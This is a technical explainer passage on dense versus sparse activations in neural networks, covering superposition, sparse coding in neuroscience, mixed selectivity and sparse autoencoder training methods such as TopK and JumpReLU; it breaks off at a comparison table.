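# Dense and sparse activations in neural networks: what changes when only a few features may be active

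## What is the difference between dense and sparse activations?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple units. Each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. The activations of one layer form a list, or vector, that represents the input at that stage. The vector is dense if most of its entries are nonzero and sparse if only a few are.

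The distinction matters in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. If a sentence activates only five units out of several thousand, a researcher can check what else activates each one. When thousands are active at once, the meaning may lie in the combination, and there are far too many combinations to check. To get sparse activations, researchers can either train the network so that few of its units are active at once, or translate a trained network's dense vectors into a sparse code without changing the network.

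### One token through a transformer block

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path of a token roughly as follows. The model starts from a stored vector for the token, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer adds information from the vectors of other tokens to this one. The MLP layer processes the token by itself and adds its result as well. Every layer takes its input from this running total, which is called the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the total into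 a score for every possible next token.

Neurons, in the sense that matters here, sit inside the MLP layer. Apart from some rescaling and constant offsets, its arithmetic is:

*h* = *f*(*W*₁*x*)

*x*′ = *x* + *W*₂*h*

Here *x* is the token's residual stream vector before the layer and *x*′ is the same vector after it. The matrix *W*₁ maps *x* to a hidden vector, typically four times as long, and *f* is a non-linear function applied to each entry separately. The simplest choice of *f* is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of *h*, the hidden vector after *f* is applied, is the activation of one neuron. The matrix *W*₂ has one column for each neuron, and the layer multiplies each column by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. A neuron with zero activation therefore contributes nothing to the residual stream for that token.

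Many transformers use the GeLU instead of the ReLU. The GeLU is a smoother function that turns an input of −1 into about −0.16 rather than zero. Very few neurons then output exactly zero, so anyone counting the active ones has to pick a threshold first.

Sparse activations differ from sparse weights. The weights are the entries of matrices such as *W*₁ and *W*₂. After training, they stay the same for every input, while the activations change from token to token. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. Either can be sparse without the other. A neuron with only three non-zero incoming weights may be active on every token, and a neuron with thousands may rarely be active.

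### Local, sparse and dense codes

The terms dense and sparse come from neuroscience, where researchers asked how a population of brain cells represents what an animal sees. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, makes the simplifying assumption that units are either on or off, and classifies codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units that are on at any one time. In a local code, a single unit is on for each item, as with the letter keys of a computer keyboard. In a dense code, about half the units are on, as in the binary ASCII codes that computers use for characters. A sparse code has a low activity ratio but uses more than one unit per item. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that ratios above a half need no separate name, because swapping on and off brings them below a half without losing information.

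How much a code can represent depends heavily on the fraction of units that are active. If exactly *k* of 100 units are on, there are 100!/(*k*!(100 − *k*)!) distinct patterns, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the capacity in bits.

| Units on, out of 100 | Kind of code | Distinct patterns | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | local | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 5 | sparse | about 75 million | 26 bits |
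| 50 | dense | about 10²⁹ | 96 bits |

With 100 units, going from one active unit to five multiplies the number of possible patterns by about 750,000. A dense code allows vastly more, but much of that extra capacity is of little use. Foldiak and Endres calculate that about 40 extra neurons would be enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

Dense codes also become ambiguous when two items are present at once and the units for both switch on. In a local code, two units are on, and it is clear which items they stand for. In a dense code with 100 units, two unrelated patterns together switch on about 75, and many other pairs of patterns would fit the result. Földiák places sparse codes in between, because they can represent several items at once before "ghost" items that nobody presented start to appear. Sparse codes are also easier to learn from than dense ones, since a single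 layer of weights is more likely to be enough to connect a pattern to the right response. Local codes are easier still, but they do not generalise, because items share no units and what the system learns about one does not help with another.

Translating a dense code into a sparse one can lose information. With 100 units, a sparse code with five active at a time has about 75 million patterns, while a dense code has about 10²⁹, so some inputs must share a sparse code unless the number of units grows. Matching the dense code with only five units active at a time would take about 1.6 million units. Földiák describes two ways to limit the loss, adding units and giving up resolution for patterns that hardly ever occur, and finds both in the brain. For example, the primary visual cortex has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres.

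Sparsity alone does not give the units a meaning, however. A code that assigned each item five units at random would be exactly as sparse as one in which each of an item's five units stands for one of its properties. With the random code, an observer could tell only which item is present. If the units stand for properties, the overlap between two patterns shows how the items are alike, and a new item can get a sensible pattern from its properties. Földiák considers what the components stand for much more significant than how many of them are active.

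### Few units per input, or few inputs per unit

"Sparse" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean that each input activates few units, which neuroscientists call population sparseness, or that each unit is active on few inputs, which they call lifetime sparseness. For language models, the usual measure of population sparseness is L0, the number of non-zero activations per token, averaged over many tokens. The measure of lifetime sparseness is a unit's activation frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. Researchers who work with learned sparse codes call a unit dense if its activation frequency is high, often using 10% as the threshold.

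The mean L0 equals the sum of all the units' activation frequencies, but different patterns of activity can give the same mean. In a layer of 100 units with a mean L0 of 5, each token might activate its own set of five units, with every unit active on 5% of tokens. This is the pattern people normally have in mind. The mean would also be 5 if the same five units were active on every token and the other 95 never were, or if all 100 units were active together, but only on one token in twenty. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like those in the last case to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code.

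Kurtosis takes into account the size of activations, which a count of non-zero entries ignores. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with most values close to the mean and a few very far away has a higher one. (Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis".) For on/off units, kurtosis is about 18 when five out of 100 are active and 1, the lowest possible value, when fifty are. But it is also about 18 when ninety-five are active, because it doesn't depend on whether the small minority is on or off. Foldiak and Endres doubt whether kurtosis is a sensible measure for responses that cannot fall below zero, such as those of ReLU neurons.

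### The choice of basis

All these measures depend on the basis, the set of coordinates used to write the vector down. The vector (1, 0) is sparse, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector is written as (0.71, 0.71), which has no zeros. Its length and the information in it stay the same. Any method that reads the vector by taking weighted sums of its entries works equally well in either basis once its weights are adjusted.

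Whether a basis is special depends on what the network does with the vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, as directions in activation space, and ask when those directions should line up with the coordinate axes. There is no evident reason why they should in the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another, so rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it would change the coordinates but not the model's outputs. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used such rotations to remove extreme values from the hidden state of Llama 2 models without changing the output, so that the numbers could be stored accurately enough in only four bits.

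Rotating the hidden vector of an MLP layer before the non-linearity *f* changes what the network computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards, because *f* acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neuron basis privileged. This somewhat favors features that line up with neurons, but features need not do so, especially if the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly (superposition).

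In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found a kurtosis far above 3 in the residual stream of a model with 200 million parameters. If features pointed in random directions, each should spread over all the coordinates, and the entries of a typical vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. Instead, in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values at some point. Yet randomly rotating a slightly modified version of the model barely changed its performance. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. The excess kurtosis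 (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes.

The large entries are real, but they seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need. The number of non-zero coordinates in the residual stream is a poor measure of how many features are active there. For neurons, the number at least corresponds to something in the computation. Finding a sparse description of the residual stream requires finding other directions in which to express it.

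### Sparse coding of natural images

Neuroscientists had faced the problem of finding such directions decades earlier. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis, according to which sensory neurons represent the signals of an animal's natural surroundings with as few electrical impulses as they can. Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned a related idea into an algorithm in 1996. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each small patch of an image *I* as a sum of basic patterns *φᵢ*, each multiplied by a coefficient *aᵢ*, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

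*E* = Σ (*I* − Σᵢ *aᵢφᵢ*)² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*aᵢ*/*σ*)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where *σ* sets the scale and *λ* sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Using |*x*|, log(1 + *x*²) or −exp(−*x*²) as the function *S* gave similar results. All three favour concentrating the activity in few coefficients. For example, with |*x*| and *σ* = 1, the coefficients (1, 1) have a penalty of 2, while (1.41, 0), a vector of the same length, has a penalty of 1.41. The algorithm found the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns held fixed, then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the average total of the two terms, and repeated this over about 400,000 patches.

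They first tried the method on artificial images whose components they knew. In one set, each image was a few striped gratings laid on top of one another. Each grating covers the whole image, so these images are dense in pixels and sparse only in terms of gratings, and the algorithm recovered the gratings. Then they trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Although nothing in the algorithm specified edges, most of the patterns became short, oriented edges at particular places and scales, much like the stimuli that excite "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex of mammals. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7.0 with the initial random patterns to 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), pays particular attention to codes with more patterns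 than the input has dimensions.

Researchers later applied the method to word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace this series of studies in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In one of the studies, from 2015, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to spot the word that did not belong in a group. People succeeded 57% of the time with groups from the original dense vectors and 71% of the time with groups from a sparse code for the same vectors. From about 2023, researchers applied the idea on a large scale to the activations of language models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector from a few active units.

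### Sparse by training or by translation

A language model performs computation that a sparse code could get wrong, unlike the images Olshausen and Field described, so it matters where the zeros come from. If training has made the network's own neurons sparse, the zeros are part of how the model produces its output, because an inactive neuron adds nothing to the residual stream and later layers have to work with the few that are active. It is still unclear what each active neuron represents, and the restriction may have made the model worse at its task.

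Fitting a code to a finished network leaves the network's performance unchanged, which Elhage and colleagues consider the main advantage of this approach in *Toy Models of Superposition*. But the network never computed the code's units, called latents, and a good fit shows only that the network's activations can be rebuilt from a few latents at a time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that this may imply little about what the network has learned. They fitted SAEs to Pythia language models and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each latent, and they scored each description by how well a language model could use it to pick out the tokens that activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

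In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas latents from the random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, which even a random network may preserve. A sparse and readable code can therefore reflect the text as much as anything the model has learned. To find out whether a model uses what a latent represents, a researcher has to change the activations, for example by removing that latent's contribution, and see whether the output changes.

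## Why do ordinary networks spread concepts over many active units?

Looking for a sparse code behind a network's dense activations makes sense only if the network represents few things at a time. The main argument that it does starts from how neurons respond to input. Some respond to one recognisable property, such as a curve in an image, but many others, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) explains this by the limited size of a layer. Text has far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons, but each property is rare. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. A layer can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, although overlapping features interfere somewhat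 when they occur together.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own neuron. Instead, each feature activates many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to early studies of word embeddings and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements.

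### A model small enough to inspect

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up data whose features they knew. Each input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. A value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into *d* numbers, where *d* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

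*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written *Wᵢ*, is the direction that stands for feature *i* in the *d*-dimensional space. The transpose *W*ᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of *h* with that same direction, and *b* adds a constant to each output. Training minimises the weighted error

*L* = Σ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)²

summed over inputs and features, where the importance *Iᵢ* sets how much an error in feature *i* costs.

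Without the ReLU, the model keeps the *d* most important features, gives each a direction at right angles to the others, and drops the rest, however sparse the data is. With the ReLU, it can store many more features when the data is sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained the model with the ReLU to store five features in two dimensions. With dense data, it kept two features and dropped three, just as it would without the ReLU. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon. Models with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, and the most important ones followed as the data became sparser.

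When a single feature *i* is active, every other output *j* should be zero but receives the overlap *Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*. In a linear model, this causes an error whether the overlap is positive or negative. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so negative overlaps cause no error. A slightly negative bias *b* also removes small positive overlaps, though it shrinks genuine signals a little. Errors remain when several features are active together, which happens less often as the data becomes sparser.

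*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, and is otherwise off. Suppose the model stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. One ReLU recovers the first feature from the positive part of *h*, and another recovers the second from the negative part. Both are right unless the two features are on together, when *h* is zero and the model misses both, so the expected error is 2*p*². If the model instead stored one feature perfectly and always reported the other as off, the expected error would be *p*. Sharing therefore has a lower expected error whenever *p* is below a half. For example, if each feature is on for 5% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

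Importance shifts that threshold. With weights *I*₁ and *I*₂, sharing gives a loss of (*I*₁ + *I*₂)*p*² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of *I*₂*p*, so sharing is better when *p* is below *I*₂/(*I*₁ + *I*₂). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing it lowers the loss only when the features are on for less than about 9% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues mapped the same tradeoff in trained models, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. Each feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given its own dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. They call this a phase change. It happens because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross.

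To measure how much room a feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

*Dᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

where *Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) repeated the experiment in 3,200 training runs and found that the scores add up to almost exactly *d*, so the models left hardly any capacity unused. The shapes themselves may be peculiar to this set-up. Elhage and colleagues suspected as much, and Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small polygons.

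### How many features can be active at once

For a rough estimate in a larger layer, suppose that each feature has a random direction of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The dot product of two such directions is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√*d*. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along a coordinate axis, the dot product is a single coordinate of the second vector. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/*d* on average. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical size of the dot product is about 0.03.

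Now take the dot product of the activation vector with one feature's direction while *k* other features are active, all with the value 1:

reading = own value + sum of *k* overlaps

The feature's own value is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Their variances add up to *k*/*d*, so the typical noise is √(*k*/*d*). The table shows this noise for *d* = 1,000 and the number of errors if the reader counts a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5.

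| Other features active | Typical noise | False alarms per 10,000 absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 130 |
| 100 | 0.32 | about 570 |
| 250 | 0.50 | about 1,600 |

The reading is almost always right when ten features are active, but with 250 active there are more than six false alarms for every feature that is really there. The noise depends on how many features are active, not how many are stored, so a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions. The activation vector is dense even with only ten active features, because each of its 1,000 entries is a sum of ten small numbers and is almost never zero. A dense vector can therefore carry a sparse set of concepts, but only while few of them are active at once.

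Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random reduces their typical overlap only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap, which implies that 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. A network can gain more by giving features that occur together directions with little overlap, and by using a better method to read the features.

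The number of dimensions needed to read the active features from a vector depends on the method. For a single linear map that must work for every combination of *k* features, this number grows almost as fast as *k*², because in the worst case all the overlaps have the same sign. An algorithm that searches for a sparse set of features matching the vector needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions if the directions are suitable. The next layer of a network cannot run such a search. It takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function, so it may be unable to recover information that the search algorithm could.

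The method used to read a layer also affects which features researchers can find. In the example with two features in one dimension, the two ReLUs recover both features almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer contains.

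### Evidence from other models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The evidence from real models is mostly indirect. In one of the studies that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in the Pythia language models that recognise compound words. Individual neurons in early layers distinguished a compound from other phrases containing one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else. Superposition predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

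Scaling provides a second line of evidence. If squared overlaps shrink as 1/*d*, and overlaps cause most of the error, a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/*d* as it gets wider. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted this relation to open language models and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix, which produces the scores for the next token, so the match is weak evidence about the intermediate layers.

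Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence than they first seem, because they have other possible causes. If two features each align with their own neuron and the network rotates both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features still do not overlap. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons even in small models with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two features, and noise during training or a penalty on activity can then keep them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

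Computing with overlapping features is also harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, which it did by sharing neurons among features. A later, apparently stronger example had a flaw. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it achieved a lower loss than it could have by handling 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had added an extra linear term to the task, and that the advantage disappeared without it.

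Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the extra term. With the usual squared error, the network served half of the features and dropped the rest, as it would if neurons could not be shared. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread its errors evenly. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The network could share neurons under either loss, but it learned to do so only under the one that penalized complete failures on some features more heavily.

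Overlap also makes a model's weights harder to interpret. A weight that connects one feature to a later neuron also connects every overlapping feature to that neuron, whether or not the connection is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they have come to regard these accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than why it gave one particular output.

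### Sparse, linear and roughly independent features

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions about the features. First, they must be rare, as the noise calculation shows. Scherlis and colleagues quantified this in a simplified model with a quadratic loss, where features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. For on/off features, this means being active on less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. Between those limits, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. The lower limit depends on the loss, however, and is 50% in the two-feature example above, which uses ReLUs.

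The features also have to be linear, meaning that each has one direction and a larger value moves the activations further along it. Many concepts appear to work this way, but some, such as the days of the week, seem to need two dimensions, where they form a circle.

The third assumption, independence, is the least realistic. The noise grows only as √*k* because positive and negative overlaps cancel. If the active features all overlapped positively with the one being read, the noise would be *k*/√*d*, which in 1,000 dimensions is 0.32 for ten features and 7.9 for 250. Real features occur in groups, such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. When Elhage and colleagues built such groups into their data, training placed features that occur together at right angles if there was room, and features that never occur together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the overlap. In a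 model with two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was almost entirely between groups. When there were too few dimensions even for this arrangement, the model merged a pair of features into one direction that represented their sum.

Overlap between related features can be useful. In the models of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), correlated features help to reconstruct one another, and their directions form clusters and rings like those researchers have found in language models. The calculation with random directions is therefore a simplification, because it treats every overlap as noise. Two features may have similar directions because they are similar in meaning, not just because the network has too few dimensions to separate them.

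### Discriminating and generalising

Brains spread concepts over many units even where neurons are plentiful, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the only reason for doing so. In the cat's cerebellum, about 7,000 input fibres feed some 200,000 granule cells, which in turn feed a single output neuron. An MLP layer's hidden vector is also longer than its input. In such an expanded layer, the share of active units affects how well the next stage can learn.

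Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this in a model whose neurons receive random mixtures of two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context. Raising the neurons' threshold leaves fewer of them active. A linear readout learns which of two classes each combination belongs to, and is then tested on noisy versions of the combinations. It must respond differently to similar inputs from different classes (discrimination) and in the same way to variations of one input (generalisation).

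Sparser activity makes different inputs much easier to tell apart, but it also makes two noisy versions of the same input look less alike. In a layer with random weights, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 share about 86% of their active units if each input activates half of the layer, but only about 64% if each activates 5% of it. For unrelated inputs, the figures are 50% and 5%. Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction of active units depends on the task and was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they examined.

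That figure depends on the kind of task. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, compared random categories with outputs that vary continuously, as in predicting how an arm will move. For random categories, the best share of active units stayed below 10% whatever the noise level or number of examples. For continuous outputs, it was much higher when the output changed slowly with the input, especially with few training examples. When the output changes slowly, similar inputs need similar responses, and a dense code lets the readout apply what it learns about one input to others like it.

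The difference may help to explain why recordings have found dense activity in granule cells, which take part in controlling movement, while only 5–10% of the corresponding cells in the fruit fly respond to an odour. Even for odours, a local code, with one cell for each odour, would be too sparse. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* points out that the fly would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond.

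### Mixed selectivity

Apart from saving space, neurons that respond to combinations of variables let a linear readout separate inputs in more ways. Suppose one neuron responds to red but not green, and another to squares but not circles. The four possible objects form the corners of a square in the space of activations. A linear readout can separate the red objects from the green ones, but it cannot put red squares and green circles in one class and the other two objects in the other, because no straight line divides the corners that way. Adding a third neuron that responds only to red squares lifts one corner out of the plane, and the readout can then make all 16 possible assignments of the objects to two classes, instead of 14. Neuroscientists call this kind of response nonlinear mixed selectivity.

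Rigotti and colleagues (2013) estimated how many dimensions neurons' responses span in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen and in what order. The task had 12 sequences and two kinds of memory test, giving 24 conditions, which can be divided into two classes in about 16.8 million ways. The more dimensions the responses span, the more of these divisions a linear readout can make. The estimate reached the maximum once the researchers had enlarged the recorded population by resampling it. A simulated population with the same noise, but in which each neuron responded to only one variable, stayed below the maximum. The number of dimensions was lower on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they made use of the high dimensionality. The researchers could also still read each aspect of the task from the population after removing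 individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect.

However, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited mixing in both of the areas it compares. More mixing is also not always better. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two models of the same colour-and-shape task. Random mixing makes the conditions easy to discriminate but generalises poorly, while neurons that respond only to what the task requires generalise well but discriminate less. But *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes can also make the representation more reliable and efficient.

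Mixed selectivity and superposition can look the same in a single neuron. But superposition fits many features into few dimensions, while mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many dimensions so that a simple readout can use their combinations. Mixing also makes the variables harder to recover separately. In a model by Orhan and Ma (2015), neurons average their responses to two stimuli. This mixing reduced the accuracy with which a linear readout could recover each stimulus, and the reduction was larger than the one caused by halving the strength of the neurons' responses.

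## How is a representation made sparse?

If a dense activation vector is a sum of a few overlapping feature directions, a sparse code for it lists the directions present and the strength, or coefficient, of each. Researchers know neither the directions nor the coefficients in advance. Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best coefficients separately for each image patch, which would be slow for billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a function that computes the coefficients in a single step.

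### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, a non-linear function and a decoder:

*z* = *Ex* + *b*₁

*f* = *σ*(*z*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *b*₂

Here *x* is an activation vector from the language model. The encoder matrix *E* has one row for each latent and produces the pre-activations *z*. The function *σ* sets most of them to zero, which gives the latents' activations *f*. The decoder matrix *D*, also called the dictionary, has one column for each latent, and the reconstruction *x*′ is the sum of the active latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The arithmetic is almost the same as in an MLP layer, but the hidden vector is usually much longer. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses 65,536 latents for vectors with 4,096 entries and keeps 50 or 100 latents active.

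To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors at one place in the network, and adjust *E*, *D* and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λS*(*f*)

As in Olshausen and Field's method, the two terms are the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, weighted by *λ*.

Early SAEs used a ReLU as *σ* and the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, as *S*. They used L1 instead of the more obvious L0, the number of active latents, because a small change in an activation usually leaves L0 the same, so L0 provides no direction for gradient descent.

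### Why an L1 penalty shrinks what it keeps

Suppose for the moment that the dictionary is orthonormal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each latent, and we can choose each activation on its own. If *z* is the dot product of the input with a latent's direction, the best activation *f* minimises

(*z* − *f*)²/2 + *λf*, with *f* ≥ 0

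The derivative with respect to *f* is *f* − *z* + *λ*, which is zero at *f* = *z* − *λ*. If *z* is less than *λ*, that value is negative and the best allowed choice is zero. The solution is therefore

*f* = max(*z* − *λ*, 0)

A soft threshold function sets every value below *λ* to zero and subtracts *λ* from the rest. When *λ* is 0.5, it reduces a feature strength of 3.0 to 2.5, even though there is no evidence in the data that 2.5 is a better estimate.

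When the directions of an SAE with a ReLU overlap, the pre-activation for an absent feature is often slightly above zero (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). Lowering the encoder bias for that latent removes these false positives, but it also lowers the latent's activations by the same amount when the feature is present.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the shrinkage in trained SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activations that minimized error. For SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, this raised the activations on average, as the derivation predicts. The correction closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty, so L1 training probably also leads to a worse choice of latents or directions.

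Another weakness of the L1 penalty is that halving every activation and doubling every column of *D* halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns at 1 or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Newer methods leave an activation unchanged if it passes a threshold. They differ mainly in how they set the threshold.

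TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the *K* largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the effective threshold varies from token to token. Because this rule guarantees sparsity, the loss can be the squared error alone, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of trying out values of *λ*. At the same L0, TopK gave a lower error than a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with the number of latents.

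However, TopK uses *K* latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. The SAE also adapts to the *K* used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised *K* after training, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many latents, solved this but made the SAE slightly worse at the original *K*.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the limit by applying it to a whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *nK* largest activations, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. In their experiments, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The lowest counts came mainly from the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. Because this method makes a token's code depend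 on the other tokens in its batch, they switched after training to a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest positive activation kept in each of many batches.

JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a separate threshold *θ* for each latent:

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise

The loss directly penalises L0, the number of active latents. With an orthonormal dictionary, dropping a latent of value *z* adds *z*² to the squared error, while keeping it adds *λ* to the penalty, so the best threshold is √*λ*. If *λ* is 0.64, for example, the threshold is 0.8.

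Learning the thresholds takes a trick, because moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given token. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, since there are always some tokens with a pre-activation close to the threshold. The slope of the average loss is

(*c* − *λ*) × *p*

where *c* is the average increase in squared error from dropping the latent when its pre-activation is right at the threshold, and *p* is the density of tokens there. If *c* is larger than *λ*, training lowers the threshold, and if it is smaller, training raises it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from tokens that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide makes it biased. They settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

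The table shows each rule applied to the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2). For BatchTopK, the batch contains one other token, with pre-activations (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). The last column gives the squared error for an orthonormal dictionary.

| Rule | Result | Active latents | Squared error |
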